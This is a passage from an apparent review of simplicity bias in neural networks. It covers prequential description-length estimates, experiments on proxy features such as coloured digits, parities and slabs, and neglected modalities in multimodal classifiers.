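The size of a trained network's weight file is a poor measure of L, because most of the file isn't needed to describe what the network learned. Marty and colleagues instead estimate L by sequential (or "prequential") coding. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains this method with another version of the Alice and Bob story. The two start with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. Alice sends one label at a time, using the network's prediction to shorten the code, and both train on each label before she sends the next. Bob ends up with the same trained network as Alice, although she has sent only labels.

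Early labels cost more than later ones because the network hasn't learned to predict them yet. The estimate of L is the total of this excess:

$$L \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\ell_i - \ell_{\text{final}}\right)$$

The total excess loss from learning a feature is the area between the learning curve and its final level on a graph of loss against the number of examples. Suppose a network learning the complex feature guesses, with a loss of 1 bit per label, until it has seen 2,200 examples, then predicts perfectly. Its total excess loss is 2,200 bits. If the learning curve for a proxy averages half a bit above its final level for 400 examples and then settles, the total is 200 bits, which is 2,000 fewer than for the complex feature.

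These curves come from networks that learn each feature separately. The network in this example could learn the intended signal from 2,200 examples if there were no proxy. The theory predicts that it will need 24,800 examples to rely more on the intended signal than on a 99% accurate proxy. A network can therefore neglect a feature even when it has enough data to learn it.

Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier applied sequential coding to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). Their best network needed 4,100 bits to send the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, about 2% of the uncompressed size. A gap of 2,000 bits is thus plausible for a simple image task.

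The estimate has a weaker foundation than the formula for N*. Treating the excess as the rule's length was only a heuristic until *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proved that the expected excess is an upper bound on the network's description length when the network fits nearly all its training labels. But the crossover depends on the difference between two lengths, and upper bounds on both don't bound their difference. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes a closely related estimate as useful but crude.

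Sequential coding can also give badly wrong results for hard features. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used it to measure how hard it was for a small network to detect whether the first and last numbers in a sequence were equal. The code for 200,000 yes-or-no labels came to about 398,000 bits, about twice the length of the uncompressed labels, because the networks trained on the first few blocks of data overfitted and made confident mistakes on the next ones.

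### The coloured-digit experiment

Marty and colleagues tested their predictions on images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was at least 5. The digit's shape was the intended signal, and its colour could act as a proxy. Each image belonged to one of two environments. Low digits were green and high digits were red in the first environment, and the colours were swapped in the second.

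In the first scenario, 75% of images came from the first environment, so colour matched the label 75% of the time and shape always matched it. To estimate each feature's complexity, the researchers shuffled every other feature and trained new networks on progressively larger samples. They also counted partly learned versions of each feature as candidates. A network that has learned only the rough geometry of digits makes more mistakes than a fully trained one, but its rule is shorter.

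Separately, they trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on the original mixture at many dataset sizes. They then shuffled one feature at a time in the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. The observed crossover was the dataset size at which shuffling the digits began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the colours. As predicted, the networks relied on colour when training data were scarce and on shape when data were plentiful.

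The researchers repeated the comparison with different feature strengths and complexities, both in this scenario and in a second one where shape competes with a more complex feature. The predicted and observed crossovers had a correlation of 0.976. The points also lay close to the line where prediction equals observation, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee. This numerical match is the main evidence for the theory, because almost any account of simplicity bias would predict that a noisier proxy loses sooner. The paper doesn't compare its predictions with those of a simpler rule, such as that a network relies on whichever feature would give better predictions on its own at that dataset size.

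The networks also changed more gradually than predicted. The theory compares rules that each use one type of feature, so the best rule drops colour all at once, but a network can combine features. If it has learned shape well enough to be right 85% of the time, encoding each label takes 0.61 bits using shape alone, but 0.51 bits if it also uses a colour cue that is independently right 75% of the time. If describing the colour rule takes 50 bits, including it shortens the total description after about 500 examples. A proxy can therefore keep influencing a network well after the intended signal has become more important, as long as the network still extracts that signal imperfectly.

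### When more data makes things worse

In the second scenario, the robust feature, shape, is the simpler one. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape could predict at most 85% of them correctly. They made the two environments equally common, so colour alone predicted nothing. They also added a watermark to each image, a column of 32 black or white pixels chosen from 50 patterns for that image's environment. The watermark alone didn't predict the label either, but it identified the environment, and the environment and colour together determined the label exactly. Because the researchers coloured the digits after flipping the labels, this rule also reproduced the wrong labels, much as a reward model might learn its annotators' mistakes.

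A network has to memorise 100 patterns to use the watermarks. As predicted, the networks relied most on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermark rule when they had more data. That rule would fail in an environment with unfamiliar watermarks. Enlarging the set of patterns delayed the switch.

Together, the two scenarios give a range of dataset sizes in which a network learns the intended signal. Suppose a proxy is right 90% of the time and takes 200 bits to encode, the intended signal agrees with the labels 97% of the time and takes 2,200 bits, and a complex rule fits every label but takes 12,200 bits. As the dataset grows, the network switches from the proxy to the intended signal at about 7,300 examples, then to the complex rule at about 51,400. If the complex rule took only 3,500 bits, this range would disappear, and the network would switch directly from the proxy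 to the complex rule.

Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the amount of training data can therefore act as regularisation. This would be difficult to use in practice because an engineer would have to know where the range ends. The paper's method for finding this requires a dataset in which only the intended signal predicts the label, and an engineer who had such a dataset could train on it instead.

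### Whether pretraining lowers the cost

The number of bits a network needs to learn a feature depends on what it has already learned. A language model pretrained on a great deal of text may need only a few labelled examples to recognise a grammatical pattern that an untrained network would need thousands to learn. Donoway and colleagues call this the difference between eliciting a capability and teaching it. If pretraining reduced the gap between the intended signal and the proxy from 2,000 bits to 200, the crossover against a 99% accurate proxy would fall from 24,800 examples to about 2,500. If pretraining made the intended signal take fewer bits than the proxy, the network would favour the intended signal at any dataset size, even with a fully redundant proxy.

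Marty and colleagues make this argument in their discussion but didn't test it, since all their networks started from random weights. Pretraining could also make the proxy easier to learn, so it would help only if it narrowed the gap in difficulty between the proxy and the intended feature.

Some older evidence comes from *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers pretrained versions of the language model RoBERTa on different amounts of text, then fine-tuned them to classify sentences. In the fine-tuning data, a linguistic feature, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", always agreed with a surface feature, such as whether the sentence contained "the". They then replaced up to 1% of the data with sentences in which only the linguistic feature matched the label.

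Models with more pretraining needed fewer of these sentences to change their preference. If the compression theory applies to these models, the switching points imply a rough complexity gap. There were 10,000 training sentences, so the gap is 10,000 times the gain per example:

| Words of pretraining | Contradicting sentences needed | Implied gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% | above 800 |
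| 10 or 100 million | 0.3% to 1% | 300 to 800 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% to 0.3% | 110 to 300 |
| about 30 billion | around 0%, varying by task | near 0 |

The model pretrained on 30 billion words usually preferred the linguistic feature to the presence of "the", even without seeing any sentences where the two conflicted. It did so less often with some other proxies, such as whether the sentence was in title case.

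Another result is harder to reconcile with this explanation. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) measured the code lengths of linguistic features in the same family of models and found that most of the reduction came within the first 100 million words. Yet the models' preferences kept changing up to 30 billion words. The two papers tested different features, and Zhang and colleagues froze the models while measuring code lengths, so the results don't contradict the theory outright, but they suggest that pretraining may affect which features a model uses in some way that these code lengths don't capture.

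Lovering and colleagues tested the link between code length and preference more directly. They fine-tuned several language models on 20 pairs of features and recorded how many examples contradicting the proxy each model needed before it stopped relying on it. The shorter the target feature's code length relative to the proxy's, the fewer examples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2 after reinforcement learning. However, these are correlations across features, and neither team changed a feature's code length to see whether the preference changed too.

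Lim and colleagues trained the same network on images of cats and dogs, with and without pretraining. The network with random starting weights relied on the proxy, while the pretrained one relied more on the animals. But its pretraining data, ImageNet, included labelled cats and dogs, so it had already learned almost the same task. Designers who want a model to recognise honesty or good reasoning may not have pretraining data so close to their task.

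### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes the number of examples but not the number of training steps. Marty and colleagues trained every network until its performance stopped improving, so their comparison doesn't show the effect of training time. A network trained for fewer steps could still be using the proxy at a dataset size well past the crossover. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) found that, for transformers, more data can even make this worse when the number of steps is fixed.

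A related theory does include training time. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of tasks, such as guessing the mixture of balls in an urn from a series of draws. A transformer can memorise the urns in its training data or learn a general method that works for any urn. With a moderate number of urns, the networks first used the general method and later switched to memorising, which predicted the training sequences better. The theory, which weighs each strategy's loss against its complexity and has three fitted parameters, predicted when they would switch. This resembles the watermark scenario, with training steps in place of dataset size. But each training step used newly generated sequences, so training time and data increased together and the experiment can't separate their effects.

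It is also unclear how well gradient descent finds the shortest description. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw et al., 2026) introduces a training objective for transformers that rewards short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

The choice of optimiser can also change which feature a network uses. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimiser, on digit images that contain a spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent did better because it concentrated on the digit. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent concentrated on the pixel, and Muon did better because it learned both features at about the same time. Marty and colleagues define a feature's cost relative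 to the whole learning procedure, so their theory allows for such differences, but the costs have to be measured again for each combination of network and optimiser. They used small networks and simple images because each measurement requires training many networks from scratch.

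## Experiments with features of known difficulty

Marty and colleagues measured each feature's difficulty. Other researchers build features whose difficulty they know in advance, then check which ones a network uses. In some of these experiments, the network completely neglects the harder feature, but the results conflict on whether that feature is missing from the network or present but unused.

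### One simple feature among many hard ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's difficulty by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs when it uses that feature alone. The simplest feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold is enough. In the harder features, called slabs, the classes alternate along a line. A five-slab feature has five intervals, so it takes four thresholds to classify every example correctly.

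Each example in their main synthetic dataset had one simple feature and 49 five-slab features, and all 50 predicted the label perfectly. The researchers also made an image version by placing a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck.

They then randomised one feature at a time to test which features the trained networks used. To randomise the digits, for example, they gave each test image a digit chosen at random, so that only the photograph still predicted the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network needs the digit. If randomising the photographs doesn't change accuracy, the network doesn't use them.

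Accuracy alone can mislead in this test. Suppose a network gives the digit 60% of the weight and the photograph 40%. It follows the digit whenever the two conflict, so its accuracy falls to 50% when the digits are randomized and stays at 100% when the photographs are randomized, just as if it ignored the photographs. Shah and colleagues therefore also compared the scores the network uses to choose its answers, which would change if the photographs had any influence.

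On the synthetic data, randomising all the slabs at once left the scores essentially unchanged, while randomising the simple feature reduced them to chance level. This was still true with 249 hard features and one simple one. On the images, four standard convolutional networks relied entirely on the digits, although one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

The paper also proves a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. The data contain a simple feature, a three-slab feature and many inputs of pure noise. After a few large training steps, the weights on the three-slab feature have barely changed, and those on the simple feature are larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs. The proof uses the hinge loss, which has zero gradient for an example once its margin reaches 1. The simple feature alone brings the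 margin almost to 1, so this is an abrupt form of gradient starvation.

### When the harder feature is more accurate

All of these features were perfect predictors, so the networks lost no accuracy by using only one. Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature uninformative on 10% of examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, and combined it with seven-slab features that predicted the label perfectly. The networks ignored the slabs and scored about 95% on new examples, even after the researchers had searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. The same networks learned the slabs and scored 100% when they were trained without the simple feature.

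Most of these networks reached at least 99.5% accuracy on their training data, so they must have memorised most of the examples that would be misclassified using the simple feature alone. This memorisation may be why they never learned the slabs, whereas Qiu and colleagues' networks, trained on fresh data, eventually learned the harder feature.

Two common remedies also failed. Averaging the outputs of several networks didn't help because they all relied on the same simple feature. Adversarial training, which adds inputs altered to cause mistakes, made networks somewhat more robust, but they still ignored the slabs.

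Hermann and Lampinen studied when a network switches between two imperfect features. Each input was a string of 32 bits. One half contained a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half contained one that required an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. They kept the harder feature right 90% of the time and varied the reliability of the easier one. The network preferred the easier feature even when it was right only 80% of the time.

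However, the training set had only 256 examples. By the compression argument, a 90% accurate feature saves about 0.25 bits per label compared with an 80% accurate one, or 65 bits over the dataset. That may be too little to justify learning an exclusive-or, so the result doesn't show that the network would have kept the easier feature with more data.

Hermann and colleagues separated reliability from ease more carefully. They drew two numbers for each example, one for the intended feature and one for the proxy, and mixed both into 100 inputs. The intended feature had a predictivity of 0.9. They made the proxy more available by multiplying it by a chosen factor before mixing. Because the two numbers were correlated, even the best possible classifier would use the proxy to some extent, so they measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier did.

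When the features were equally predictive, networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred the proxy even when it was less predictive. A proxy with a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification of the intended feature produced a clear bias. Deeper networks were more biased than shallow ones. Networks with only linear units showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced it.

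This result differs from the earlier one-layer linear example, in which a feature three times as large supplied nine-tenths of the score. Many different weights fitted the labels in that example because both features were always right. Here each feature is sometimes wrong, so there is a single best combination, and a linear model can offset a feature's larger size with a smaller weight.

The paper derives the bias for very wide networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Such a network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger aμ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero. For a linear network, the theory predicts no difference. In the experiments, a predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 1.28 and 0.85 to μ = 1.04, so the less reliable feature would become dominant if amplified by a factor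 of more than 1.24. A feature with a predictivity of 0.6 would need a factor of about 5.

These figures are only a rough guide. The derivation assumes that examples vary very little within each class, which would make both features almost perfect predictors. It also replaces the network's kernel with a simpler formula. It predicts which feature has more influence, but not how much more.

The same pattern appeared in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on bird images like those in Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 while varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where it didn't match the bird fell much faster than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy. These changes didn't make the bird more predictive, so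 the background's availability must have contributed to the original errors.

### Parities as features of adjustable difficulty

Slabs and exclusive-ors provide only a few levels of difficulty. In a larger study, Paren used parities, whose difficulty can rise in small steps.

A string's parity label is 1 if the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. Suppose only the first and third positions of a four-bit string count. The string 1001 has one 1 in those positions, so its label is 1. The string 1011 has two, so its label is 0. Changing just one of the two bits that count always reverses the label.

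Parities are hard to learn because no single bit predicts the label. Half of the strings that begin with 1 have the label 1 and half have the label 0, so a network gains nothing until it finds both positions that determine the label. In Paren's features, half the positions determine the label, which gives six possible sets of positions for strings of four bits, 70 for eight bits and 12,870 for 16 bits. Longer strings therefore make a feature less available, while breaking the rule on some examples makes the feature less predictive.

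Paren compared a small transformer with a plain fully connected network, first on one perfect parity at a time. With 8,000 training examples, both could learn parities of up to 16 bits. The fully connected network learned 22-bit parities when it had ten times as many examples. The transformer got worse with more data if the number of training steps stayed at 10,000, and improved only when training lasted longer as well. The table shows its average accuracy on an 18-bit parity, where guessing gives 50%:

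| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training data | 10,000 steps: new data | Steps scaled with data: training data | Steps scaled with data: new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% | 54% | 82% | 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% | 76% | 87% | 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% | 55% | 79% | 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised the training data. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it learned nothing, but it solved the task when trained for ten times as long. The two settings are identical at 8,000 examples, so the five-point gap on new data in that row gives an idea of how much the averages vary by chance.

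Paren argues that varied data slow a transformer's learning even when it sees each example equally often. On a 22-bit parity, the transformer reached 90% training accuracy with 24,000 examples, but only 77% with 240,000 examples and ten times as many steps. On new data, its accuracy was 60% with the smaller dataset and 70% with the larger one. Much of the higher training accuracy must therefore have come from memorisation, which is harder with a larger dataset, so this comparison is weak evidence that the transformer learned the parity itself more slowly. The more convincing evidence is that it failed to learn parities of 12 bits or more after 10,000 steps on examples that never repeated.

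### Several parities at once

Next, Paren trained both architectures on data with two parity features. One always had eight bits and a predictivity of 0.85. The other had six to 12 bits, and its predictivity ranged from 0.5 to 1. Whenever the more predictive feature was wrong, the other was wrong too, so combining them couldn't improve on the more predictive feature alone.

With 80,000 or more examples, both architectures used the better feature in every combination. The transformer trained for more steps as the dataset grew, while the fully connected network always trained for 10,000. With a fixed number of steps, the transformer again got worse as the data increased, until it learned neither feature, so reliance on the proxy doesn't explain that final failure.

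These results also show why, in the compression theory, a feature's complexity has to be measured on a real network. Specifying which half of the positions matter takes about 10 bits for a 12-bit string and 6 for an eight-bit string. A learner that chose the shortest description would switch from the eight-bit feature to a perfect 12-bit one after about six examples. The networks needed far more examples because gradient descent has to search for the right positions, which is much harder than specifying them.

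A harder test combined one perfect feature with five weak ones, each right only 60% of the time. The weak features had two, four or six bits, and the perfect one had between two and 14. Training lasted 100,000 steps. With 8,000 examples, both architectures reached about 99.9% training accuracy. They struggled to use a perfect feature of 10 bits or more when the weak features had four or six bits, but with two-bit weak features they could still learn a perfect feature of 12 bits and failed only at 14.

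The easiest weak features did the least harm, which is surprising because easier proxies should compete more strongly with the intended signal. They may have done less harm because they add fewer bits to the input, and the network has to find the few positions that matter among all the bits. Five two-bit features add 10 bits, while five six-bit features add 30.

Gradient starvation is also an unlikely explanation for the failures. If the weak features' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. By the earlier formula for a proxy that is sometimes wrong, a proxy with that accuracy reduces the average pull on the perfect feature only from 0.50 to about 0.44, which leaves plenty of signal until the network starts memorising. Measuring how much harm the weak features did as proxies would require replacing them with random bits and comparing the results.

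When every example was new and so could not be memorised, the fully connected network improved at every level of difficulty, but the transformer often did worse than with 8,000 repeated examples. More data can therefore help one architecture learn the intended signal but keep another from learning it in the same number of steps.

In the last experiment, the five features ranged from a four-bit parity that matched the label 60% of the time to a 12-bit parity that always matched it. Neither the transformers nor the fully connected networks came close to perfect accuracy. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer scored about 78%, far better than any fully connected network. With more data, the fully connected networks overtook it, and the transformers never fitted their training data completely.

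Paren concludes that transformers handle unreliable features better, while fully connected networks handle complicated ones better. But at the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters. It also used weight decay and dropout, which discourage memorisation. The fully connected network used neither, so some of the transformer's tolerance for noise may come from these settings.

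### Noise that favours a simpler rule

In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a similar strength in transformers, and a weakness that can be mistaken for it. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time. They computed each label from a clean string of bits, then flipped some of the bits before showing the string to the network. The intended signal was the rule that produced the labels from clean strings, and there were no separate proxy features.

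Noise can make a simpler rule the better predictor. Suppose the label is 1 only if three particular bits are all 1, and each bit has a 30% chance of being flipped. If the noisy input is 111, the chance that the original was also 111 is only 0.7³, or about 34%. The best guess is therefore 0 even for 111, so the most accurate rule for noisy data is to always answer 0, which is wrong for a clean 111.

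For parities and for majority votes among an odd number of bits, the rule behind the labels is also the best predictor on noisy data. Transformers learned these functions well. In tests on majority votes with 2,000 examples and modest noise, the median of 300 transformers did better than the best of 300 LSTMs. Testing only on parities and odd majorities would suggest that transformers are generally good at recovering a clean rule from noisy inputs.

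The researchers then generated 3,200 random rules, each depending on five to eight bits. On noisy data, the transformers were nearly as accurate as possible. On clean data, they usually failed to reproduce the rule, and they did worse when the best rule for noisy data was much simpler than the true one. In many of these cases, any learner that minimised its loss would have chosen the wrong rule, so simplicity bias isn't needed to explain the failure.

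To test for simplicity bias directly, Peters and colleagues built a task whose true rule was almost as accurate on noisy data as a much simpler alternative. The transformers learned the simpler rule, while the LSTMs memorised their training data and learned neither. The researchers then added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, which is how often changing one input bit changes the answer. Transformers could then learn the true rule, but only if the term's weight fell within a narrow range. The term didn't help when the simpler rule was much more accurate on noisy data.

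### Missing from the network or merely unused

The randomisation test can show that a network doesn't use a feature, but not whether the network represents it. If it does, retraining the last layer on a small set of balanced examples may be enough to make the network use the feature.

Kirichenko and colleagues reused Shah and colleagues' combination of digits and photographs, but also tested digits that predicted the label 95% or 99% of the time. Even at 99%, a decoder could recover the car-or-truck distinction almost as well as a network trained without the digits could learn it. The distinction was hard to recover only when the digits always predicted the label.

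This result is much better than the one Shah and colleagues got with a 95% accurate simple feature, where the networks ignored the slabs. The kind of hard feature may explain the difference. Convolutional networks are designed to extract shapes from photographs, but Shah and colleagues rotated their synthetic data at random, so the network had to find the direction along which each slab lay.

Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the background always matched the bird. Accuracy in the worst group was 38% on ordinary test images but 94% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. In their Waterbirds networks, the score for a whole image was roughly the sum of the scores for the bird and the background, so a background can outweigh a bird that the network recognises when the bird is shown alone.

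However, these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many species of bird. The result shows only that training with a fully redundant proxy didn't erase the bird features they had already learned, and they might not have learned those features from these images. The digit experiments are better evidence of learning because those networks started from random weights.

Hermann and Lampinen found the opposite with their exclusive-or feature. A decoder could read it reliably from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it to classify. Nonlinear decoders did little better, so the feature wasn't stored in a form that a linear decoder would miss. Individual input bits were still about 80% decodable, so the network had kept some information about them without computing their exclusive-or.

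Both results make sense if a network still represents a hard feature when the feature's parts are useful for something else. Edges and textures help to recognise many things, so a network may represent much of what distinguishes a car from a truck even if it never uses that distinction. The exclusive-or of certain bits has only one use, so computing it does not help a network that relies on the easier feature.

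*Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* describes a case in between, in which the network used both features in a fixed order. In the training images, the digit 1 always appeared with a car or a cat. On test images with every combination of digit and photograph, the network first used the digit, the easy proxy, to narrow the options, and answered "car" or "cat" for 99.7% of the images with a 1. It then used the photograph, the intended signal, to choose between them. When a 1 appeared with a dog, the network almost always answered "cat", the closer of the two.

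Even when retraining the last layer works, some reliance on the proxy can remain. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign lesions, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch beside them. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without patches from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on benign lesions without patches from 94% to 78%.

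Heat maps of individual units suggested one reason. Some units responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but responded to the patch instead when one was present. The last layer can only raise or lower the weight of a whole unit, so it can't keep a unit's response to the lesion while discarding its response to the patch. Le and colleagues caution that such maps may be inaccurate, and show only a few examples.

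The accuracy figures also suggest that the patches still affected the network's predictions. After retraining, it correctly classified 99% of malignant lesions with patches, compared with 86% of those without. No real malignant images had patches, so the patches were pasted in. The retrained layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would make its accuracy on those images misleading.

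### Removing the easy feature during training

Retraining the last layer can't recover the intended signal if it is missing, so a remedy has to act earlier. In *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, Tiwari and Shenoy (2023) try to remove easy features while the network is still learning. They attach a small auxiliary network to an early layer and train it to predict the label from that layer's output. Its errors don't update the main network, so it can find easy features without strengthening them.

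At regular intervals, the method freezes the auxiliary network and adjusts the early layers until the auxiliary network's predictions are as close as possible to uniform guessing. This erases the features the auxiliary network had found. The main network then resumes training and has to use other features. Attaching the auxiliary network at a later layer lets the method find and erase more complicated features.

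The researchers tested the sieve on Shah and colleagues' digits and photographs. In an ordinary network, a decoder could partly recover the photograph's class from early layers but not from later ones. With the sieve, the class became easier to recover from later layers. The sieve also stopped the network from using the digits, as accuracy fell to 49% when the photographs were random. However, the network still learned little about the photographs. When the digits were random, accuracy rose only from 58% to 62%, far below the 95% that a network can reach on the photographs alone.

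Removing the proxy worked much better on coloured digits, where the proxy was colour. Accuracy with random colours rose from 57% to 99.5%. Telling a 0 from a 1 is much easier than telling a car from a truck, so removing the proxy may be enough only when the intended signal is fairly easy to learn.

In both tests, Tiwari and Shenoy chose the sieve's settings using validation images in which only the intended feature predicted the label. These images also provide information about which feature to keep. Without them, a sieve could erase the intended feature if it were the easier of the two to learn.

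The method can also help without this information. In an experiment on photographs of human activities with typical backgrounds, such as climbing on rocks, the researchers chose the settings using only ordinary training images. Accuracy on unusual backgrounds rose from 35% to 66%. The networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they probably had other useful features to use once the sieve suppressed the background.

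### Hand-built features and large pretrained models

Warstadt and colleagues' experiments suggest that a feature that is hard for a small untrained network may be easy for a large pretrained language model. We therefore can't use a list of features that are hard for untrained networks to predict which ones a large pretrained model will neglect. Availability still matters after pretraining, though. Hermann and colleagues found that altering the background also changed how much ImageNet-pretrained networks relied on it.

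Parities are unusual because learning part of one does not improve accuracy. A network that has found seven of the eight relevant positions still does no better than chance. Most qualities that designers care about can be learned gradually. For example, a model that follows only half of an argument can still judge it better than chance, and gradient descent can increase that small advantage. The 10-bit limit in Paren's experiment therefore has no obvious equivalent for a feature such as honesty.

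The effect of scale is also uncertain. Paren's networks had three layers, and changing the architecture, dataset size or training time reversed some of the results. Paren suggests that similar effects are most likely in tables and other structured data with a limited training budget, but has not tested for them on natural data. Extrapolating from these networks to models with billions of parameters would be risky, even just to predict whether more data would help.

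The randomisation test is also hard to apply to text. Shah and colleagues could change a digit without touching the photograph beneath it, but an answer's accuracy, tone and length all depend on the same words, so changing one often changes the others. Experiments on multimodal networks are closer to the hand-built ones because these networks receive images, sound and text as separate inputs, which researchers can randomise or remove one at a time.

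## Neglected modalities in multimodal networks

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* that a video classifier that receives both pictures and sound often does worse than one that receives only pictures, even though it could do at least as well by ignoring the sound. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, not all of which involve a neglected modality.

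### When a second input lowers accuracy

Wang and colleagues trained networks on Kinetics, a set of short videos labelled with 400 human actions. Some networks used only one type of input, either images, sound or optical flow (the estimated motion between frames), and others combined these types using late fusion.

| Inputs | Accuracy on training videos | Accuracy on new videos |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 90.0% | 72.6% |
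| Optical flow | 75.1% | 62.1% |
| Sound | 85.9% | 19.7% |
| Images and sound | 95.6% | 71.4% |
| Images and optical flow | 91.9% | 71.3% |
| Optical flow and sound | 83.2% | 58.3% |
| All three | 96.5% | 70.0% |

Every combination of inputs did worse on new videos than its best single input did alone. Most combinations also fitted the training videos better, which is a sign of overfitting. The sound network overfitted worst, since it must have memorised most of the training videos it got right. In a joint network, memorised sounds lower the training loss, which shrinks the gradient reaching the image encoder, but they don't help with new videos.

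Wang and colleagues' explanation is that modalities overfit at different rates, so no single training schedule suits them all. Stopping early enough to limit the overfitting left the image encoder under-trained. They measure the quality of a stretch of training by the overfitting-to-generalisation ratio:

$$\text{OGR} = \left|\frac{\Delta O}{\Delta G}\right|$$

Here ΔO is the growth in the gap between training and validation loss, and ΔG is the fall in validation loss. Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each modality its own classifier and loss, alongside the joint loss, and weights each loss in proportion to G/O². This keeps the ratio low if the modalities' overfitting is uncorrelated. With the accuracies in the table as a rough substitute for losses, the formula gives weights of 0.65 for images, 0.01 for sound and 0.33 for the combination. The researchers estimated 0.63, 0.01 and 0.36.

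With those weights, the network with images and sound reached 74.7%, or 75.8% when the researchers updated the weights during training. Equal weights gave only 70.8%, so the extra losses weren't enough by themselves. The successful weighting gave sound's own loss almost no influence, so it's unlikely that the original network did badly because it neglected sound. It had probably learned too many patterns in the sound that were useless on new videos.

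A second modality can also help without any special treatment. On a subset of AudioSet, where the task is to recognise sound events, ordinary joint training reached an average precision of 36.5, compared with 29.1 for sound alone and 22.1 for images alone. But joint training can hurt performance outside video too. *SiMO* (2026) reports that an object detector trained jointly on cameras and LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser, did worse than one trained on LiDAR alone. The paper attributes this to LiDAR presenting three-dimensional shape more directly than cameras do, which is a difference in availability.

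### Measuring what each modality adds

A joint network's accuracy doesn't show which modality the network relies on. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, measured this in networks with two branches, one per modality. Fusion modules let each branch use information from the other. Each branch makes its own prediction and has its own loss, and the network averages the two predictions.

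To cut one branch off from the other modality, the researchers replaced the incoming signal with its average over the training set. They then calculated the conditional utilisation rate, the share of a branch's accuracy that it loses when cut off:

$$u(m_1 \mid m_0) = \frac{A_0 - A_0'}{A_0}$$

A₀ is the accuracy of the branch for modality m₀ when it also receives m₁, and A₀′ is its accuracy without m₁. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour and depth video, the rate was 0.63 for depth given colour and 0.01 for colour given depth. This means that the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth, while the depth branch lost only about 1% without colour. If the colour branch had been right 80% of the time, for example, removing depth would have reduced this to about 30%.

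These rates measure reliance, and a low rate may be harmless. Colour may have little to add once the network knows the depth.

Wu and colleagues propose that joint training is greedy, meaning the network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns from faster and then stops learning from the other. They tested this by training dozens of networks on each of three tasks, with different learning rates and starting weights. When the modalities differed, the average gap between the two utilisation rates was about 0.4 for gestures, 0.3 for coloured digits and 0.1 for front and rear views of objects. When both branches received the same modality, the average gap was about zero, so the architecture had no built-in preference for one branch.

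They also estimated learning speed by comparing gradient size with weight size in different parts of the network. Differences in speed correlated closely with differences in utilisation, but this doesn't show which caused the other. As a stronger test, the researchers changed the speeds by adding training steps that favoured the slower modality whenever the speeds drifted too far apart. On the object views, this nearly eliminated the average gap in utilisation and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 91.4%. Choosing the steps at random raised accuracy by the same amount, so using measured speed to choose them didn't improve accuracy further there. On gestures, accuracy rose from 79.8% to 80.2%, which is less than the variation between runs.

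Another experiment penalised the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. Stronger penalties made the networks rely more on one view. This fits the compression account, because leaving out a modality is an easy way to simplify a network.

### Whether the faster modality is under-trained too

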